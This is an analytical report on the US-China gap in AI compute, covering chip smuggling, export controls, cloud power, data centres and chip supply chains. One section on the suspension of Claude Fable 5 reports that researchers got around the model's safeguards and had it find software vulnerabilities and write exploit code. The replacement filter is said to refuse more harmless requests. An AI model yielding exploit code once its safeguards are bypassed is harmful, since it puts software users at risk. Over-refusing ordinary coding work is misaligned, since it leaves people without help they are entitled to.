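Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power from satellite images. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power its chips can use. The buildings in one zone had so few cooling units that they probably held no powerful AI chips. Elsewhere on the site, Cottier and Bye found four buildings suitable for such chips. Three were already running, because blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning.

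They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, which gave a total of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts that the fourth building will start up in late December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, when the site would reach 141,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

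A country can have a lot of compute without having the largest site, so comparing the largest sites is a poor guide to national totals. Site size matters more for training a frontier model, which is easier when tens of thousands of chips are close together.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the number at both points.

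The diversion method starts with alleged cases from indictments and news investigations. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could account for at its sites. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrives at a median of 530,000.

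The resale method starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000. For its final estimate, Epoch AI combines the results of the two methods, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities.

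The diversion method depends most on the share of diversion that investigators have found. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly because authorities detect roughly that share of tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. The two methods also use some of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Trade statistics provide further evidence of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have much more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

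Smuggling matters far more to China than to the world total. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 8% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but they would make up most of China's compute.

#### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this offshore computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's entire output for the year, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the US rule on remote access took effect, so it may now be too high. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. China's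 position therefore depends heavily on how well the United States enforces its rules abroad.

### Capital spending

Rhodium Group estimates that American hyperscalers' capital investment in 2025 was about ten times that of their Chinese counterparts. The hyperscalers' spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that they were planning for similar growth that year. It expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP.

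Chinese spending is lower but growing faster. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. The total excludes ByteDance, a private company and the largest Chinese spender. If all Chinese spending doubled in 2026 while American spending grew by 70%, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would fall from 10:1 to about 8.5:1.

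The gap in compute is wider than the gap in spending because Chinese buyers get less computing power per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much peak computing power per dollar as Huawei's best 2026 chip, assuming prices of $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more than peak computing power for some kinds of work.

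American companies may not be able to keep up this growth. Capital spending now takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so further large increases would need either much higher revenue or more borrowing.

### Electricity

Companies can't immediately get more chips or power by spending more money. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that chip production was now limiting how fast companies could build. Most of that production is abroad. Inside the United States, the main limit is electricity.

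A large data centre can use as much power as a city, so the local utility has to check that the grid can carry the load before connecting it. The connection often requires new lines and substations, which can take years to build. Substations need large transformers, most of which the United States imports. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, but then they need turbines or other equipment that is in short supply.

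China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the data company Haver Analytics, more than the United States, India, Russia and Japan combined. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has just over 24 gigawatts of data centres, which would use about 210 terawatt-hours a year at full power, or 2% of the country's 2024 demand. China's grid companies plan to invest over $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, and builders there routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that this growth in power supply could help China narrow the AI gap.

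However, China's less efficient chips offset much of this advantage. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, even without counting cooling. OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. A gigawatt at Horinger therefore supports roughly half as much compute, and Nvidia's newer chips should widen the difference. Rhodium Group makes a similar adjustment, which reduces its estimate of China's effective power surplus.

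In the SemiAnalysis figures, the United States has 56 gigawatts of data centres, 2.3 times as much as China, but about seven times as much AI compute. Many data centres in both countries do ordinary computing rather than AI, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that China is shorter of good chips than of buildings or power. Its data centre industry has high vacancy rates alongside a shortage of AI capacity. China's spare electricity would become much more valuable if the country could get more chips.

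### What could lower the American share

Most of the world's AI compute is new, so the American share could fall quickly if more deliveries went elsewhere. If the United States took 60% of new compute for a year instead of 78%, its overall share would drop from 72% to about 65%.

Other countries already have some of the sites and power they would need. SemiAnalysis figures for the end of 2026 put data centre capacity at about 15 gigawatts in Asia and the Pacific outside China, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. By this measure, which includes ordinary computing as well as AI, the United States has only half of the world's capacity.

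The largest plan is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to compute, the campus could hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Its share would be much smaller by the time it was finished. War has made the Gulf a riskier place to build. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out.

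Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, in October 2025. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would have around 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were Nvidia B300s, each site would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's. Google's hub would lower the share of computing power located in the US, but not the share owned by American companies. The European sites could lower both if European companies or governments owned the chips.

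Sales to China could have a larger effect than any of these projects. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

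## What power does control of cloud and models give Washington?

American companies run most of the world's cloud and make the leading models. The US government can therefore obtain data that foreigners store with those companies, stop foreigners from buying or renting advanced chips, and force a model offline worldwide within hours. The chip controls have had the largest effect so far. Cutting off a model works fastest, but it is also the easiest for foreign users to guard against, because they can switch to models they can download. Washington also has power over nearly all frontier training, because it happens under American law.

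### Cloud market shares and the CLOUD Act

Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. Their combined share has grown slowly, from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports a newer Synergy figure of 67%, but that figure may cover a narrower market, since a four-point rise in two quarters doesn't fit the earlier trend. These figures leave out smaller American providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, so the total American share is higher.

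The three companies are stronger still in Europe. Synergy estimated in July 2025 that they held 70% of the European market, while all European providers together held 15%, down from 29% in 2017. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority found that month that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of customer spending on cloud infrastructure.

American courts can compel access to data stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them, if investigators have a warrant or another valid order. An appeals court had ruled in 2016 that the older law did not cover emails Microsoft kept in Dublin, and that dispute was still going on when Congress acted. Providers can ask a judge to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's special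 procedure for this applies only to the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never get French citizens' data without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the keys themselves, but this is harder with AI, because a model normally has to process the unencrypted text.

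The CLOUD Act lets investigators read data but does not let them cut off a customer. In Farrell and Newman's terms for network hubs, it provides the panopticon effect but not the chokepoint effect. Washington relies on sanctions and export controls to deny service.

### Chip export controls

Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips, but the foreign direct product rule brings the chips under American law. Anyone who wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted buyer must apply to BIS for a licence.

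The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the present export controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. The first version covered chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test and so covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to stay under the new limits.

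In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also added the first control on model weights (a model's trained parameters), which applied to certain advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

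That announcement caused confusion about older requirements. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have used it to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance dated May 31, 2026, that the licence requirement for such subsidiaries was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed.

The administration changed direction several times on direct chip sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, in return for 25%.

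The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. BIS used to presume it would refuse such licences, but now it reviews applications case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, make sure the buyer has safeguards against unauthorised remote use, and certify that American customers have enough supply. The Federal Register text also caps each seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships for use in the United States.

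By then the decision also depended on Beijing, which has held up large-scale imports of the H200s stored in Hong Kong. The Chinese government seems willing to delay chips that its developers badly want in order to protect itself from another US policy reversal and preserve a home market for Huawei.

The controls have still done much of what their designers intended. Rhodium Group finds that they keep China's computing power substantially below the American level. Smuggling and foreign cloud services have made up part of the shortfall. Rhodium Group also largely attributes Chinese companies' focus on cheap open-weight models and on using AI in industry to the controls.

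Washington has also used export controls to bargain. In September 2025 it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. It suspended the rule for a year that November. In exchange, China suspended some of its controls on minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

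### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. The new rule keeps much of that position, but restricts the physical chips that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute.

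The threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is low for training a frontier model. That many H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would take about seven and a half months to perform the 6 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between connected sites. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model.

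The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS will consider other licence applications case by case, so the rule falls short of a ban. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need those licences if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which helps Washington keep track of the chips but gives American firms a commercial advantage.

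BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among possible penalties. Enforcement will be difficult because a data centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). BIS may still grant some licences, so the delay could be shorter. Even a shorter delay would matter, because Moonshot makes the strongest Chinese model in Epoch AI's data.

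The rule came out the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

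### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story.

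The order left Americans in the United States free to use the models, but it covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and a later account. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

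Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | None | Public users of Fable 5; selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Licence requirement for both models | Nobody, after Anthropic disabled them |
| June 26 | Exemption for listed organisations using Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| June 30 | Licence requirement withdrawn | Fable 5 still offline for the public |
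| July 1 | None | Fable 5 users worldwide |

The count of organisations comes from Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In his final letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The controls had lasted 18 days. Some foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on June 30.

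#### The reason for the order

Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the alarm to Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

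Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld a capability from the whole world that a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique. Officials may reasonably have worried that someone would find a broader technique.

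The order probably denied little to ordinary Chinese customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that since September 2025 the company had barred users in China and other restricted regions, as well as companies anywhere that were majority-owned from those regions. Most people who lost Fable 5 were therefore Americans or customers in countries that Washington was not trying to restrict. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

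Washington gained influence over Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to new models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government research.

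#### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the order: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. Commerce's use of that regulation to support a requirement on all foreigners worldwide was also unprecedented.

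Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a further difficulty in the export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the rules already exclude object code, the form of software that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. Extracting a model's abilities from its answers looks similar.

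A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government withdrew the order a week later. Members of Congress had also asked whether Commerce had followed the required notice procedure, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The House has passed a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate has not. If enacted, the bill would make a future order easier to defend. The power was still useful in June despite its weak legal basis, because Anthropic complied within hours.

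### The American AI Exports Program

The government also tries to gain influence by promoting exports of American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign customers. The groups the government selects can get diplomatic help and apply for federal loans and guarantees.

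The strategic idea is that a country that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on American systems will find those systems expensive to replace and will have less reason to buy from Huawei or Alibaba. For the customer, the main drawback is that leaving is difficult. Financing can lower the price of an American package, but it can't guarantee that the next US administration will keep the service running. Rhodium Group criticises Washington for assuming that governments will readily give up sovereignty in return for access.

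### Sovereign clouds and open-weight models

European governments have responded with rules about who may run their most sensitive systems. France's SecNumCloud certificate requires protection from non-European law and limits non-European shareholders in a provider to 24% each and 39% together. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework that scores cloud services on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership, legal exposure and supply chains, for use in a tender worth up to €180 million. The tender is tiny compared with a world cloud market of $119 billion a quarter, though public buyers often influence what private ones demand.

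American companies have adapted to these rules. Amazon opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and management, but Amazon still owns it. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, goes further. It runs Google's cloud software under French control, and it received the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. This arrangement gives its customers much better protection against American data requests, but S3NS still needs Google's updates and Nvidia's chips, which American export controls could reach.

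After Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative.

Protection is much easier with models, because Washington can't switch off an open-weight model that a company runs on its own computers. Rhodium Group found that the Fable 5 shutoff fed a backlash among businesses and middle powers, which increasingly see closed American models as a threat to their sovereignty. It describes companies adopting a frontier model for the hardest work and a cheap open-weight one for routine tasks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American pressure may send customers to the competitor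 that Washington most wants to hold back.

Whether using these powers weakens them therefore depends on what customers can switch to. Despite complaints, there is little sign so far that customers are leaving the American cloud in large numbers. The big three's share rose slightly from 2023 to 2025, even as European concern about dependence grew, because moving a large organisation's data and software is slow and expensive. Market data from after the Fable 5 shutoff could look different.

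A business can change models much faster, sometimes by editing a few lines of software. The shutoff probably doesn't explain the growth of Chinese open-weight models, which were already popular for their low price. But it gave even satisfied customers a reason to keep a second model ready, and those who do will suffer less from the next shutoff. An 18-day interruption that mostly affected friendly users looks like a poor use of this power.

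Chip controls lose their effect more slowly. They will eventually weaken because they encourage China to buy from Huawei and build its own factories. But China probably would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and it can't quickly replace the foreign memory and chipmaking machines it lacks. Frequently reversing the controls may do more damage than keeping them strict, because it gives Beijing a reason to become independent while still letting in some of the chips.

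### Conditions on frontier training

The US government could also regulate AI development. The developers with the most compute are American or American-owned, so a US law could cover nearly all frontier training. A company that moved its training abroad to avoid the law would still be American, and it would need chips subject to export controls.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day wait of this kind, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei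 opposes a general pause.

The most serious objection is that Chinese developers would not be bound. If American companies waited and Chinese ones did not, the main effect might be to shorten the American lead. Amodei himself described a version of this problem to the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025. He said that if the two countries were neck and neck, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead, and he worried about what this would mean for American safety legislation.

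A 90-day wait equals more than half of a five-month lead, but only a third of a nine-month one. Waits before several successive models could add up to more than the whole lead. The lead should shrink by less than the total wait, because the wait would restrict only the use of a new model in building its successor. Developers could still sell the model and continue their other research. Chinese developers that distill American models would also have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

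Export controls are the other part of Amodei's answer. Anthropic argues in an essay on the United States and China in 2028 that they help protect the democracies' substantial lead in compute. An American safety law couldn't require Moonshot to test its models, but chip controls can limit how large a model Moonshot can train. The two policies support each other because the controls give American companies more time, and the law would have them use some of it for safety. This works only while the controls remain effective, and even then Chinese companies can publish dangerous open-weight models that nobody can recall.

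Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on Chinese competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit because large developers can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But the required waits would also slow Anthropic, which has one of the strongest models.

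Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, though Trump could still veto one. China might also introduce limits. Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers to reach Mythos-level hacking ability within months, and thinks this could renew Beijing's interest in regulating frontier models. It sees both governments moving towards a common framework for restricting who can use the most dangerous ones. Such an agreement would answer the objection better than any American law, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

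## Where are the chips made?

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using memory mainly from South Korea. The United States can now make some of the processors in Arizona, but it still relies on Taiwan to join them to their memory. New American plants will reduce this dependence only slowly, because TSMC is building more than twice as many advanced plants in Taiwan as abroad.

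### Logic, memory and packaging

A shortage of processor dies (also called logic), high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging can hold up a finished AI chip.

Chipmakers name each generation of logic technology in nanometres, though the names no longer measure any part of the chip. The leading AI chips of 2025 used the 3- and 5-nanometre generations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data puts TSMC's share of world capacity in these generations at about 90% (range 85–95%). Samsung and Intel are the other leading-edge manufacturers. China is far behind in both volume and technology. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's combined capacity at 7 nanometres.

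SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. Micron has the other 15%. Although Micron is an American company, it makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

TSMC also dominates packaging. In its CoWoS process, processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the dies and the memory. Epoch AI finds that virtually all high-end AI chips use CoWoS. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023, and analysts expected that to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

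The main shortage in AI chip production has shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory ran short instead. The four companies' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

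Logic wafers were easier to get because AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge capacity. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four AI chip designers combined, so the designers could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. That will become harder as Nvidia moves to 3-nanometre chips with its Rubin generation.

### The parts of an Nvidia B300

The B300 made up 63% of the AI chips Nvidia sold at the end of 2025. According to Nvidia's specifications, it has two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Eight memory stacks of 36 gigabytes each sit around the dies, for a total of 288 gigabytes.

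Epoch AI estimates that the wafer used to make the dies costs about $17,500. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 62 dies of 800 square millimetres each. Large dies often contain a flaw, and Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85%. At a 65% yield, one wafer gives 40 good dies, enough for 20 B300s.

A packaging wafer costs about $17,000. If it holds 15 B300s and 95% of them work, it yields about 14 finished chips. A packaging failure also destroys the dies and memory already attached, which raises the cost of every part.

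The memory price is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts the component cost of the older H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, at $3,480. Subtracting the likely cost of the other parts leaves roughly $15 per gigabyte, and the table uses that price for the B300.

| Part of one B300 | Supplier | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | TSMC | $900 | 12% |
| Eight HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | $4,500 | 62% |
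| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | $1,200 | 16% |
| Circuit board, power delivery and other parts | Various | $700 | 10% |
| Total | | $7,300 | 100% |

The individual costs are rough, but the shares are close to Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips in general: 63% for memory, 15% for packaging and 13 to 14% for logic. At the $40,000 price Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, a B300 sells for more than five times the cost of its components. Nvidia could therefore afford much higher prices for scarce parts, but paying more can't get a new packaging line built within a few months.

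A stoppage in Taiwan would quickly affect Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the dies about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the chip and starts packaging them about eight weeks before. Nvidia keeps few finished chips in stock. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's stock in January 2026 had cost roughly $4 billion to $5 billion to make, excluding H200s intended for China. That is about a month of the company's spending on components.

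### How data-centre spending becomes imports

Companies were expected to spend more than half a trillion dollars on American data centres in 2025, and much of the equipment came from abroad. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a Federal Reserve note (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), measures this trade with three customs categories that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. US imports in these categories rose from $6.3 billion in July 2023 to $24.3 billion in July 2025, according to the note's Accessible Data. They totalled about $130 billion in the first seven months of 2025.

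Taiwan supplied about $13 billion of the July 2025 imports, or just over half. In the second quarter of that year, its exports of these goods to the United States were worth about 14% of its GDP. The figure was 4.5% for Mexico and 2.6% for Vietnam.

The trade figures are imprecise, partly because the three categories include products unrelated to AI. Imports under the customs code for standalone graphics processors are far lower than TSMC's output for Nvidia would suggest, probably because most processors arrive inside servers or on circuit boards. Mexican factories also assemble servers from Taiwanese parts, so imports recorded as coming from Taiwan somewhat understate US dependence on it. On the other hand, the import bill overstates what Taiwan earns, since much of the price of an Nvidia server goes back to Nvidia.

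In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort customs codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure. This wider measure includes power equipment, cooling systems and refined copper. Horwich (2026) reports in *Much more than microchips* that imports of these goods grew 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew less than 3%. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of these imports. China supplied less than a tenth, but trade in finished equipment reveals little about how much the United States depends on Chinese materials.

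### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona project has grown from a $12 billion plan in 2020 to one worth $265 billion. President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at a ceremony on December 4, 2026, but TSMC told Reuters that its commitment had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC's current plans are for six chip factories (fabs), two packaging plants and a research centre, and it intends to add more.

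| Arizona plant | Technology | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 (5-nanometre family) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 (3-nanometre) | Building finished; production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 (2-nanometre and its successor) | Equipment due from September 2027; production planned by 2030 |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Site preparation under way in July |
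| Fifth fab | More advanced than A16, not specified | Construction began in December; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction; reportedly due to open by 2028 |

The first fab has dispelled some early doubts about making advanced chips in America. Its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab is also contributing to profits. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, but Apple puts several chips in each device, and many are much smaller than the dies in a B300.

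TSMC has never published the fab's current output, but it originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month. That would be roughly a tenth of TSMC's total output in the 5-nanometre family, which Epoch AI estimates at about 190,000 wafers a month in late 2025.

TSMC has changed the schedule for its second Arizona fab more than once. It planned to start 3-nanometre production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022), then postponed the start to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Even on the new schedule, Arizona will start making 3-nanometre chips almost five years after Taiwan did.

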